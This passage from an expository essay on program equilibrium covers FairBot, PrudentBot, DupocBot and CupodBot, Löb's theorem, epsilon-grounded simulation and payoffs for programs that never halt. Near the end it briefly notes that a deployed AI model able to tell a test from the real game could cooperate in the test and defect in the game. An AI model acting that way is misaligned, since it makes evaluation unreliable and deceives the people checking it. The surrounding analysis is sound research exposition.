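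Charging for memory can also produce cooperation. Halpern and Pass consider a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasts a known number of rounds, where players in an ordinary equilibrium defect in every round. Tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs no memory in their model. Without the charge, the best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which takes memory because the player must count the rounds. If later rounds count for less, then in a long enough game even a small charge for memory exceeds the gain from that final defection. It is then an equilibrium for both players to use tit for tat, even though neither can read the other's program.

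### What the charge assumes about real costs

Fortnow's discount is a fraction of the payoff, so the same computation reduces the payoff by more when the stakes are higher. This suits rewards that lose value with delay better than it suits an electricity bill, which doesn't depend on the reward. *Explanatory equilibrium*, a model of AI agents that justify their decisions to one another, instead adds up separate penalties for the text an agent produces, the delay and the lost opportunity to act (*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, 2026). In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), a simulation of evolving programs, every operation uses one unit of energy, even an invalid instruction.

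The difference affects the equilibria. Adding 100 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't change the equilibria of the ordinary game, or of a program game that subtracts a fixed amount per step. Under Fortnow's rule, mutual cooperation now gives each player 103δᵗ, and a player who deviates gets at most 101. Defecting at once therefore becomes more attractive if CliqueBot's comparison takes more than about 20 billion steps. With the original payoffs, the limit was 1.1 trillion.

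Subtracting a constant from the payoffs can cause a worse problem by making some of them negative. Discounting makes a loss smaller, so the player benefits from delay and would prefer a program that never halts. Fortnow and Santhanam restrict their model to positive payoffs partly for this reason.

Fortnow also uses the same δ for both players. Fortnow and Santhanam allow different rates because a faster computer has the same effect as more patience. If both players' payoffs halve after one second, but the first player's computer performs a million operations per second and the second player's performs a trillion, the discount per operation is about 10⁻⁶ for the first player and 10⁻¹² for the second.

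Neither model charges for the size of a program. In the factoring game, Bob could submit a program containing a table of every number Alice might send and its factors. Looking up the answer would take little time, but the table would grow exponentially as d shrinks. Fortnow and Santhanam show that if Bob may choose a new table for each value of d, he wins in the limit even if factoring is hard. Their uniform equilibrium rules this out by comparing only programs that stay fixed as d changes, which indirectly limits hardware.

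It also matters whether one player can see that the other has saved on computation. In a trust game from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Alice decides whether to trust Bobble, who has instructed an AI to cooperate or defect. She can pay to simulate the AI first, but she may prefer to save the cost and trust it blindly. Bobble can take advantage of this, and in one equilibrium the AI defects 7% of the time. If simulation is too expensive, Alice walks away, as she does in the game without simulation. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) notes that both players still do better in the equilibrium with occasional simulation than when Alice walks away. In Fortnow's program game, by contrast, a player who leaves out the check has to submit a different program text, which the other program can detect and punish.

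Finally, these models charge for running a program but not for finding it. Halpern and Pass assume that players know the charge for running each program and can identify the best one at no charge. They consider this reasonable for players with long experience of the game. For other players, choosing a program may take more computation than running it.

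## Third view: let programs search for proofs and fall back on a default action

Two programs that run each other can loop forever. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with FairBot, a program that reasons about its opponent's text instead of running it. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise.

The proofs start from Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since every text has a Gödel code, arithmetic can express claims such as "program Q cooperates when it reads FairBot's text". FairBot cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, because that program's behavior is easy to prove from its text. PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true claims, so FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, such as an unconditional defector. A player facing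 FairBot therefore gets 3 if both programs cooperate and at most 1 otherwise. So two FairBots are an equilibrium if they cooperate with each other.

In this form, FairBot is not quite a program. Oesterheld points out that no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, and a search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) therefore limit the search. Their version, DupocBot (for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches the texts of up to k characters for one that proves the opponent cooperates. If it finds none, it plays its default action, which is to defect. There are finitely many such texts, so DupocBot halts against every opponent, even one that runs forever.

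### Why two FairBots cooperate

When two FairBots meet, each one's move depends on whether it finds a proof about the other. Two DupocBots both cooperate if k is large enough. Vladimir Slepnev had already proved the corresponding result for unlimited searches in an unpublished draft, using a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do, around 95% expected the searches to run out and both programs to defect.

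Write □φ for the arithmetical statement "φ has a proof in PA". Löb's theorem is:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then PA can prove the statement itself. So PA can prove □φ → φ only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. Everything PA proves is true, but PA cannot prove this about itself in general.

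Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to two FairBots that may have different texts. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if B is provable, so □B → A. Likewise, □A → B. PA can prove both implications from the programs' texts.
2. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of A and a proof of B.
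3. By the first step, both programs would then cooperate. So PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The theorem avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ is provable, then φ", and suppose that PA proves □φ → φ.

1. If Ψ has a proof, PA can check that proof and so also prove that Ψ is provable. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof of φ. Hence □Ψ → □φ.
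2. Together with □φ → φ, this gives □Ψ → φ.
3. But □Ψ → φ is exactly what Ψ states, so PA has now proved Ψ.
4. Since PA has proved Ψ, it can also prove □Ψ, and φ follows.

FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation, so a proof that both programs cooperate would make them both cooperate. Mutual defection might seem just as consistent, since both programs would defect if neither found a proof, but a proof of mutual defection would not cause them to defect.

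Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and use different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms include a common core strong enough for the argument. In an extreme example from Barasz and colleagues, two FairBots cooperate even though one's axioms include the claim that PA is consistent and the other's include the claim that it is inconsistent.

### PrudentBot and the need for a stronger theory

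FairBot earns 3 against an unconditional cooperator when it could earn 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. They compare the unconditional cooperator to a cold virus that could mutate and make its host sicker but does not, since nobody feels obliged to spread the virus in return.

Their PrudentBot cooperates only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
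- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

An unconditional cooperator fails the test with the defector, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy.

The extra axiom is necessary because FairBot defects against an unconditional defector only if PA has no proof that the defector cooperates. As Oesterheld explains, an inconsistent PA would prove every statement, including this false one, and FairBot would cooperate. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires assuming that PA is consistent. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, but PA+1 includes PA's consistency as an axiom. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would no longer cooperate with its own copy.

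PrudentBot also has to check how the opponent treats a third program. Suppose a program searches only for proofs about how the opponent acts toward it. If this program cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, as an unconditional cooperator does. The program therefore cannot distinguish the two and has to cooperate with both.

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on which statements are provable about how its opponent acts against it and against certain simpler programs. A game between any two modal agents has exactly one outcome. This is an advantage over the conditions that van der Hoek and his coauthors studied, which refer directly to the other player's move and may have several coherent outcomes or none. An algorithm can also compute this outcome in finite time, although the agents' own proof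 searches have no limit.

### How the default action changes the outcome

Critch and colleagues use a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p[k] be a statement about programs with limit k, such as "two DupocBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose the proof system can show, for all sufficiently large k, that p[k] is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. Then p[k] has such a proof for all k above some threshold, because a single proof of fixed length covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k mainly adds the characters needed to write that number, about log k, so the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough.

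The same theorem can lead to mutual defection. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") reverses DupocBot's rule: it cooperates by default and defects only if it can prove, within the length limit k, that the opponent will defect. When two CupodBots play each other, a short proof of mutual defection would make both defect. By the theorem, such a proof therefore exists for large k, and both programs defect.

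| | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for a proof that the opponent | cooperates | defects |
| Default action | defect | cooperate |
| Against an unconditional cooperator, large k | cooperates | cooperates |
| Against an unconditional defector, large k | defects | defects |
| Against its own copy, k too small for any relevant proof | defects | cooperates |
| Against its own copy, large k | cooperates | defects |

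When the proof-length limit k is large, the two programs act alike against constant programs but take opposite actions against their own copies. When k is too small for them to find a proof, they take their default actions. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates even with an unconditional defector, because the proof that the defector defects doesn't fit. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough for it to find the proof and defect.

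CupodBot seems nicer than DupocBot because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it, whereas DupocBot sometimes does. Critch and colleagues report that many readers expect CupodBot to reach mutual cooperation more easily. But CupodBot cooperates whenever it finds no proof that its opponent will defect, so a program whose defection is hard to prove can exploit it.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

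When DupocBot meets CupodBot, no self-fulfilling proof settles the outcome. Critch and colleagues conjectured that for large k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Critch and colleagues could not use the programs' apparent symmetry to prove that the two play opposite actions, because exchanging C and D in the programs did not exchange them inside the proof checker.

Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture by choosing a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. Critch and colleagues had only listed properties that the system should have. The new system, S, adds two symbols to PA, one for cooperation and one for defection. An extra axiom states that one of them equals 0 and the other 1, without specifying which is which. The length of a proof is its number of symbols, and every symbol counts the same. The argument then runs as follows:

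1. Exchange the two action symbols throughout any proof in S. The result is another valid proof of the same length, because the axioms treat the two symbols alike.
2. Exchange C and D throughout DupocBot's text, including in the statement it tries to prove. The result is CupodBot with the same limit k.
3. When the two programs meet, the statements they try to prove are therefore mirror images. Either both searches succeed or both fail, so the programs play opposite actions.
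4. DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k, not just large ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, the player with DupocBot gets 4 and the player with CupodBot gets 0. So two CupodBots are never an equilibrium, because each player gets 3 if they both cooperate or 1 if they both defect, and either player could get 4 by switching to DupocBot.

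The argument depends on the choice of proof system. If one action had a longer name than the other, exchanging the names could push a proof that barely fit over the length limit. The outcome might be the same in such a system, but this argument would not prove it.

Duclaux and colleagues checked all their results in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. About 96,000 of them prove that S can verify its own proofs without making them too long, which the bounded version of Löb's theorem requires. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the length of the verification grows in proportion to the length of the proof. The Lean code proves a weaker, polynomial bound, which is enough.

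Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a mistake about DIMCID, a program described by Critch and colleagues that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had stated that DIMCID cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k it defects against every program. If DIMCID defects, then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true because its first half is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

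### Pairs whose outcome is still unknown

Duclaux and colleagues examined all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program paired with a copy of itself. They determined the outcomes of 69. In the other nine, one program's move depends on whether it can prove, within its length limit, a statement that is true only because another proof search fails.

One of these pairings is between DupocBot and CupodTrollBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot's text is different, so CupodTrollBot's search fails and it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates.

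DupocBot has to prove, within limit k, that CupodTrollBot's search with the same limit will not find a proof that the two texts are the same. Proving that the texts differ is easy but insufficient, because if S contained a short contradiction, it could also prove that they are the same, and CupodTrollBot would defect. If DupocBot's proof fits within the limit, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and CupodTrollBot cooperates.

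No general rule can guarantee that such proofs fit within the limit. One counterexample is a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. So there is no such proof, which means the program defects and the statement it searched for a proof of is true.

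This example does not settle what happens with CupodTrollBot. For any number n, S can prove that none of its proofs of at most n symbols leads to a contradiction, because this is a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that S's proof of this fact must have at least nᵋ symbols for some constant ε > 0. Whether about n symbols are enough is an open question. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DupocBot can prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, then about n symbols are enough. In their main analysis, they assume that proofs of this kind do not fit within the limit, and then they repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption.

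PrudentBot has the same problem when its searches are limited. The unlimited version can use PA+1 to show that another program's search in PA fails. Duclaux and colleagues construct a limited version that uses S for both tests. Against DupocBot or a copy of itself, this version reaches mutual cooperation if the proof that the search fails fits within the limit, and mutual defection if it doesn't. So it is unknown whether the limited version still achieves the cooperation that Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to achieve.

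### The cost of searching

Going through every possible text takes time that grows exponentially with the length limit. With 100 different characters, there are 10²⁰ texts of length ten, and ten characters are far too few for a useful proof. Even at one step per text, Fortnow's suggested reduction in payoff for running time would leave a player with practically nothing. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that the computations might be intractably long and present their theorems as showing only that this kind of cooperation is possible. Duclaux and colleagues also prove what the programs do, because running the searches would be impractical.

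Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the list began with the proof that two DupocBots cooperate, both programs would finish in a fraction of a second. Against less predictable opponents, a program could use the methods of existing proof software to try promising proofs first. They conjecture that two DupocBots that search this way could run on an ordinary computer.

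A better search order helps only when there is a proof to find. Against an unconditional defector, DupocBot still has to go through the whole list before it defects. A lower limit would shorten this search, but it could also make two DupocBots defect against each other. Nobody knows how low the limit can safely be. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but does not specify it, and Levine lists finding an explicit value as an open problem.

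Shorter proofs would also help. The post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* replaces Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor and estimates that the resulting proofs are about three times more efficient. Let x be the statement that every member of a group cooperates. The post *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that the group cooperates if there is a proof that it does. By the lemma, if the members cooperate whenever they can prove that the group is trustworthy, then they cooperate. The argument needs no self-referential sentence like Ψ:

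1. If x is provable, then □x → x is provable too, because it follows from x.
2. The members therefore cooperate if x is provable, which means that the group is trustworthy.
3. This reasoning is itself a proof that the group is trustworthy, so its members cooperate.

### Programs that are too opaque to prove things about

DupocBot requires a proof that its opponent cooperates. A program may cooperate reliably but have such tangled code that no short proof can show it. DupocBot defects against that program, and both players lose the benefits of cooperation.

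Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this because it rewards players for submitting programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. DupocBot also cooperates with programs that give others the same incentive by cooperating with any program that can easily be shown to cooperate. This answers the objection only if players can choose clear programs and expect to meet opponents like DupocBot. Critch and colleagues leave open when a population that includes DupocBots would evolve toward programs that reward clarity. Duclaux and colleagues note that a large gap remains between these simple programs and neural networks.

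A program could instead act on incomplete evidence about its opponent. Levine suggests using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and revises them as new proofs appear, so that no efficient betting strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits. A program could then cooperate if it thought its opponent was likely enough to cooperate. But it would lose FairBot's guarantee, because it might cooperate with an opponent that defects.

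## Fourth view: let programs run each other and stop at random

A program can find out what its opponent will do by running it, with no need for a proof. The obstacle is the endless regress between two copies of M, the program that runs its opponent and copies the move. *Robust program equilibrium* avoids this regress with a program that sometimes cooperates without running anything. This program, ε-grounded FairBot, follows two rules:

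1. With a small probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program with ε-grounded FairBot's own text as input, and play the move it returns.

The two rules take three lines of Python, as in the post *A failed solution to open-source game theory*. With ε = 1/8, the program can toss three coins and cooperate immediately if all three land heads.

### One run of two copies

Suppose both players submit ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1. Each copy draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates immediately if the number is below 0.1. Player 1's program might run like this:

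1. It draws 0.62, so it runs player 2's program.
2. The simulated copy of player 2's program draws 0.35, so it runs player 1's program.
3. The simulated copy of player 1's program draws 0.04, so it cooperates without running anything.
4. The simulation of player 2's program copies this move, and player 1's actual program copies it in turn.

Player 2's actual program makes its own draws, so its chain of simulations may be longer or shorter. But a chain ends only when some copy cooperates, and every program above that copy repeats the move. Both players' programs therefore always cooperate.

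Each copy starts another simulation with probability 1 − ε, so the probability of at least k nested simulations is (1 − ε)ᵏ. This shrinks to zero as k grows. The program therefore halts almost surely, meaning with probability 1, although no fixed limit holds for every run. The expected number of nested simulations is

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε.

With ε = 0.1, that is 9 simulations, and the chance of 50 or more is about 0.5%.

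The two players can use different values of ε, and only one value has to be positive. With ε = 0, the program is M, so M halts and cooperates against an ε-grounded FairBot with a positive ε.

### Why defecting does not pay

Suppose player 1 submits ε-grounded FairBot and player 2 switches to a program that defects against it with probability q. When player 1's program simulates player 2's, the simulation gets the same input text as the actual program but fresh random numbers, so it also defects with probability q. Player 1's program defects only if it runs the simulation and the simulation defects, which happens with probability (1 − ε)q.

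In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a player gets 1 for defecting and 3 if the other player cooperates. Player 2 therefore expects

q + 3(1 − (1 − ε)q) = 3 + q(1 − 3(1 − ε)).

Mutual cooperation has a payoff of 3, so player 2 gains nothing by switching if 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, which means ε is at most 2/3. Oesterheld states the same bound for two programs with different values of ε.

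A smaller ε makes defection less attractive but takes more computation:

| ε | Expected nested simulations when two copies meet | Payoff from always defecting against the program | Program's own payoff against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 3.7 | 0.1 |

As the last column shows, an ε-grounded FairBot has probability ε of cooperating with a program that defects against it. This is a disadvantage compared with CliqueBot and the proof-based FairBot, which never cooperate with such a program.

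The equilibrium also depends on running time not reducing payoffs. If it does, as in Fortnow's model, a player would do better to submit an unconditional cooperator, which gets the same 3 without running any simulations. The other player's ε-grounded FairBot would still cooperate. But once one player cooperates unconditionally, the other gains by defecting.

In the interview with Oesterheld, Filan called the long chains wasteful because the copies mostly just run one another. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a compiler could detect that every chain ends in cooperation and that each later step copies that move. The compiler could then return "cooperate" without running the chain.

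### The link to repeated games

Within a single run, an ε-grounded FairBot acts like tit for tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The deepest simulation is like the first round, where the program cooperates because there is no earlier move to copy. Each program above it copies the opponent's move from the round before, and the actual program plays the last round, which is the only one that affects the payoffs.

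The payoffs match too. Suppose a repeated game ends after each round with probability 0.1, so it lasts ten rounds on average. If tit for tat plays against a constant defector, the defector gets 4 in the first round and both players get 1 in every later round. The expected totals are 13 for the defector and 9 for tit for tat. Multiplying by ε = 0.1 gives 1.3 and 0.9, the payoffs in the table.

Oesterheld's general version, the ε-grounded πBot, can use other strategies for repeated games between two players. Here, π is a strategy with a first move and a rule for responding to the opponent's last move. With probability ε, the program plays the first move. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and applies the rule to the result. Oesterheld proves that the program inherits properties of the strategy, such as how much more an opponent can earn than the player using the strategy.

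However, the program sees only one earlier move by the opponent. It cannot use grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent's first defection and then defects forever, because that requires the whole history. It also cannot use win-stay, lose-switch, which repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise. The program would have to simulate itself as well as the opponent to do that.

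### Why running two programs can go on forever

Running two simulations instead of one can prevent a program from halting. The problem also arises in three-player games, where a program might want to run both of the others. Suppose each program stops with probability ε and otherwise runs two programs that follow the same rule. Each program then starts 2(1 − ε) simulations on average. With ε = 0.1, the expected number of simulations is 1.8 at the first level, 3.24 at the second and about 357 at the tenth.

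Cooper and colleagues calculate how likely such a program is to halt. Let f(t) be the probability that its simulations go at most t levels deep. A program that starts no simulations has depth 0, so f(0) = ε. For depth at most t, the program must either stop immediately or start two simulations that each go at most t − 1 levels deep:

f(t) = ε + (1 − ε)f(t − 1)².

If f(t − 1) is at most ε/(1 − ε), then

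f(t) ≤ ε + ε²/(1 − ε) = ε/(1 − ε).

Since f(0) = ε is below this bound, f(t) stays below it at every depth. When ε is less than 1/2, the probability of ever halting is therefore at most ε/(1 − ε), which is less than 1. For ε = 0.1, the first values of f are 0.1, 0.109 and about 0.1107, and the bound is about 0.111, so the program runs forever about 89% of the time. Raising ε above 1/2 would make it halt almost surely, but more than half the time it would then choose its move without looking at the other programs.

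Sometimes one simulation is enough even with three players. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, each player who cooperates gives everyone 1, including themselves, and each player who defects keeps 2. A program can cooperate with probability ε and otherwise run one of the other two programs, chosen at random, and copy its move. Suppose player 1 switches to a program that defects with probability q. Let p be the probability that each of the other programs defects. Each of them simulates player 1 half the time and the other unchanged program half the time, unless it stops immediately, so

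p = (1 − ε)(q + p)/2, which gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

Player 1 gains q by defecting and loses 2p because the others defect more often. Player 1 does not benefit from the switch if ε is at most 1/3.

This works because a program can punish everyone by defecting, without identifying who defected first. In another game from the paper, players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish either of them only by moving 3 from that player to the other. If player 1's program simulates only player 2 and the result is a defection, it cannot determine whether player 2 started it or was responding to player 3. Punishing player 2 by mistake would reward player 3. Cooper and colleagues show that no scheme with a single simulation per program can sustain cooperation in this game.

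### Making the simulations stop together

Their improved programs avoid endless branching by controlling the random numbers that the simulations use. Each program receives a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 as input and is otherwise deterministic. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If this count, T, is 0, the program plays its first move. Otherwise, it runs every player's program, including its own, on shortened versions of the sequence.

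For example, with ε = 0.1 and a sequence that begins 0.52, 0.83, 0.04, the count T is 2. The program then works as follows:

1. It runs all the programs on the sequence that starts at 0.04. They play their first moves, which make up round 1.
2. It runs them all on the sequence that starts at 0.83. There T is 1, so they run one another on the sequence that starts at 0.04 and respond to round 1. Their moves make up round 2.
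3. It chooses its own move for round 3 based on both earlier rounds.

Every simulation has a smaller T than the program that started it, so the simulations can go at most T levels deep. The program can run any number of opponents and read the full history, so it can use grim trigger or win-stay, lose-switch. The payoffs such programs can sustain depend on whether they share random numbers.

Cooper and colleagues compare this method with one that DiGiovanni and Clifton published in 2023, in which an outside device checks how deep each simulation is and stops all simulations at the same depth. The 2023 method also requires access to the probabilities with which programs choose their moves, whereas Cooper and colleagues' method requires only the moves themselves.

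The improved programs halt almost surely against one another, even if each uses a different positive ε, because the sequence eventually contains a number below the smallest ε. Every program that starts at that number stops without running anything.

A second theorem covers the case in which one player submits some other kind of program. All the programs still halt almost surely if this program does not run itself against the same opponents, starts only finitely many simulations, and halts if they do. It may pass on the random sequence unchanged or remove numbers from the front, up to some fixed limit. The theorem also excludes sequences that have no chance of arising at random. Otherwise, a program could pass on an endless list of 0.9s, and an improved program with ε = 0.1 would search it forever for a number below 0.1.

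### Running time and stored results

A program can halt almost surely and still take unreasonably long to run. Suppose three players submit improved programs with the same ε. When T is 1, a program starts 3 simulations. When T is 2, it starts 6 directly, and 3 of those start 3 more each, for a total of 15. In general, the total is 4ᵀ − 1. When ε = 0.1, T is 9 on average, and a T of 9 leads to 262,143 simulations.

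Large values of T are rare, but as T increases, the number of simulations grows faster than the probability of reaching T falls. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time is infinite if at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2.

But most of these simulations are duplicates. A program with the same inputs and the same random numbers always returns the same move, so each result needs to be computed only once. With n players, there are at most nT different simulations when all the programs use the same ε. In the example, storing the results reduces 262,143 simulations to 27. The expected running time is then finite and grows no faster than a power of 1/ε, as long as the strategy can choose a move from the history in a reasonable time.

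### Advantages over comparing texts and searching for proofs

Unlike CliqueBot, an ε-grounded FairBot treats two programs alike if they act alike toward it, even if their texts differ. It also does not need to analyze the opponent's code. Cooper and colleagues argue that simulating an opponent is therefore more practical than proving how it will act when the opponent is as opaque as a large neural network. They suggest that the programs could be prompts that players write for a language model.

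Duclaux and colleagues describe simulation and proof as closely related, because a completed run proves what the program does on that input. But a run of a program that randomizes shows only one of the program's possible moves.

Oesterheld also proves that an ε-grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. If the proof-based program cooperates, the ε-grounded program does too, whether or not it runs the simulation. PA can prove this from the program texts, so by Löb's theorem both programs cooperate, as two proof-based FairBots do. The pair is an equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3.

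PrudentBot needs a small change because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector, and an ε-grounded FairBot does so only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot instead requires a proof that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector with at least some chosen probability. If that threshold is at most 1 − ε, both programs cooperate.

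Like the proof-based FairBot, an ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with an unconditional cooperator and gives up the extra payoff from defecting. Oesterheld is unsure how serious this is, because the opponent might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators. A program that defected against the first would then lose the cooperation of the second.

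### What simulation requires

An ε-grounded FairBot must be able to run its opponent on an input of its choice, but it does not need to read the opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues note that people may be able to query a deployed AI model without seeing its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Being able to query the model could be enough if it responds in a test as it would in the actual game. A model that could tell a test from the game could cooperate in the test and defect in the game, which would usually earn it 4. A program game rules this out by giving the simulated program the same kind of input as the actual one.

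The improved programs require more control, because they must be able to run an opponent again with random numbers that they supply. If the opponent ran on its owner's computer and drew its own random numbers, the simulations would no longer stop together. If a program ran two or more such opponents, the simulations could again branch endlessly.

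## What a program that never halts is paid

The payoff for running forever matters even though every program halts in the equilibria described so far. An equilibrium depends on what players would get if they switched programs, and a switch can set off an endless loop, so looping can serve as a threat.

Suppose two programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma each check whether the other's text is the expected one, and loop forever if it isn't. If both checks succeed, player 1's program cooperates and player 2's defects, so player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 4, the most player 2 can get in the base game. Player 1's minimax value is 1, so if all programs had to halt, player 1 would switch to a program that always defects. Here that switch makes player 2's program loop, and the result depends on the payoffs the rules assign when a program never halts.

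The same threat can also sustain mutual cooperation if both players submit a version of CliqueBot that loops instead of defecting when the texts differ. The table shows which of the two pairs of programs is an equilibrium under each rule, ignoring Fortnow's small reduction for running time.

| If a program never halts | Payoffs when player 1 defects and player 2's program loops | Is (0, 4) an equilibrium? | Is (3, 3) an equilibrium? | Real counterpart |
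|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players get −1 | −1, −1 | yes | yes | deadlock |
| Its player gets 0, the other gets the best payoff for their move | 4, 0 | no | no | forfeit |
| Its player gets 0, the other gets the worst payoff for their move | 1, 0 | no | yes | forfeit without a prize |
| It counts as defecting | 1, 1 | no | yes | missed deadline, default "no" |
| It counts as cooperating | 4, 0 | no | no | missed deadline, default "yes" |
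| Payoffs are undefined, and only switches after which all programs halt count | none | yes | yes | none |

### A penalty for both players

Suppose both players get −1 whenever either program fails to halt. If player 1 submits anything other than the expected program, player 2's program loops and player 1 gets −1 instead of 0. The pair of programs is therefore an equilibrium, even though it gives player 1 less than the minimax value. The same threat can sustain any other outcome of the base game, because every outcome gives each player more than −1. Two programs that always loop are also an equilibrium, because if one player's program loops, the other player gets −1 whatever they submit.

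Suppose both players get x, instead of −1, when either program fails to halt. A player can guarantee x by submitting a program that always loops, and the opponent can hold them to x by doing the same. The lowest payoff a player can get in equilibrium is therefore exactly x. If x is 1, this is the usual bound for the Prisoner's Dilemma. If x is 2, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because either player would do better by looping.

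In effect, this rule adds a third action, "stall", to the base game. The minimax value of the enlarged game is −1, and the folk theorem's bound holds with that value. The original description of the base game was wrong because it left out this action.

Suppose two companies let their software negotiate a contract that needs both signatures. If either program never answers, the negotiation deadlocks, there is no contract, and both companies lose. A company that can stall therefore has a real threat, and an analysis that ignores stalling will overestimate the payoff the other company can guarantee itself.

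### Forfeits

In Fortnow's model, a player whose program never halts gets 0, and the opponent gets the best payoff their own move allows. If player 1 switches to an unconditional defector, player 2's program loops, and player 1 gets just under 4 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. The loop therefore rewards the defection it was supposed to deter. To punish a deviation under this rule, a program has to halt and defect, as the ordinary CliqueBot does.

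The rule is like a forfeit, where one side wins a match because the other doesn't show up. It suits situations where one party can go ahead alone if the other never answers.

In Fortnow's alternative version, a player whose opponent's program never halts gets the worst payoff for their own move. A defector then gets 1 against a looping program, so the pair that gives player 1 nothing is no longer an equilibrium, but 1 is too little to make anyone deviate from mutual cooperation. A loop has the same effect on the other player as the harshest reply to their move, and the looping program does not need to find out what the move was.

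Under this rule, a program that loops can push its opponent below the minimax value in other games. In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a player who tosses a coin has an expected payoff of 1/2 against any opponent who has to choose a side. Against a program that loops, the player gets 0, because either side counts as the losing one. Fortnow's equilibrium programs can also hold a deviating player to 0, but they do it by running the deviator's program and replying to its move.

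### A default move

Another approach is to treat a program that never halts as if it had made a fixed default move, and Oesterheld suggests defection. Player 2's loop then counts as defecting, so player 1 gets 1 by defecting and the threat fails. The usual bound holds whichever move is the default, because looping adds no new actions to the base game.

The choice of default still matters for programs that run each other. M, for example, runs its opponent and copies its move. If endless running counts as defection, two players who both submit M get 1 each. This is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 3 by switching to a program that always cooperates.

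If endless running counts as cooperation, two copies of M cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching. M matches any move its opponent returns, and if the opponent never halts, M never halts either and both count as cooperating. A player who switches to another deterministic program therefore gets 3 or 1, never 4. Randomizing doesn't help either, because if a program defects with probability q, M also defects with probability q, and the player who switched gets 3 − 2q on average. M therefore sustains cooperation under this rule without a proof search or a small chance of stopping.

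However, no algorithm can detect every run that never halts, so a practical version of this rule needs a deadline. M then has the same weakness as the time-limited program that cooperates by default. A player can get 4 by submitting a program that idles until just before the deadline and then defects.

Rules with a deadline and a default are common outside game theory. A committee may count a missing vote as a "no", and a subscription may renew unless the customer cancels in time.

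### No payoff, and the condition that repairs it

Cooper and colleagues leave payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt against one another. In their model, a program is a best response if it does at least as well as every alternative with which all the programs still halt almost surely.

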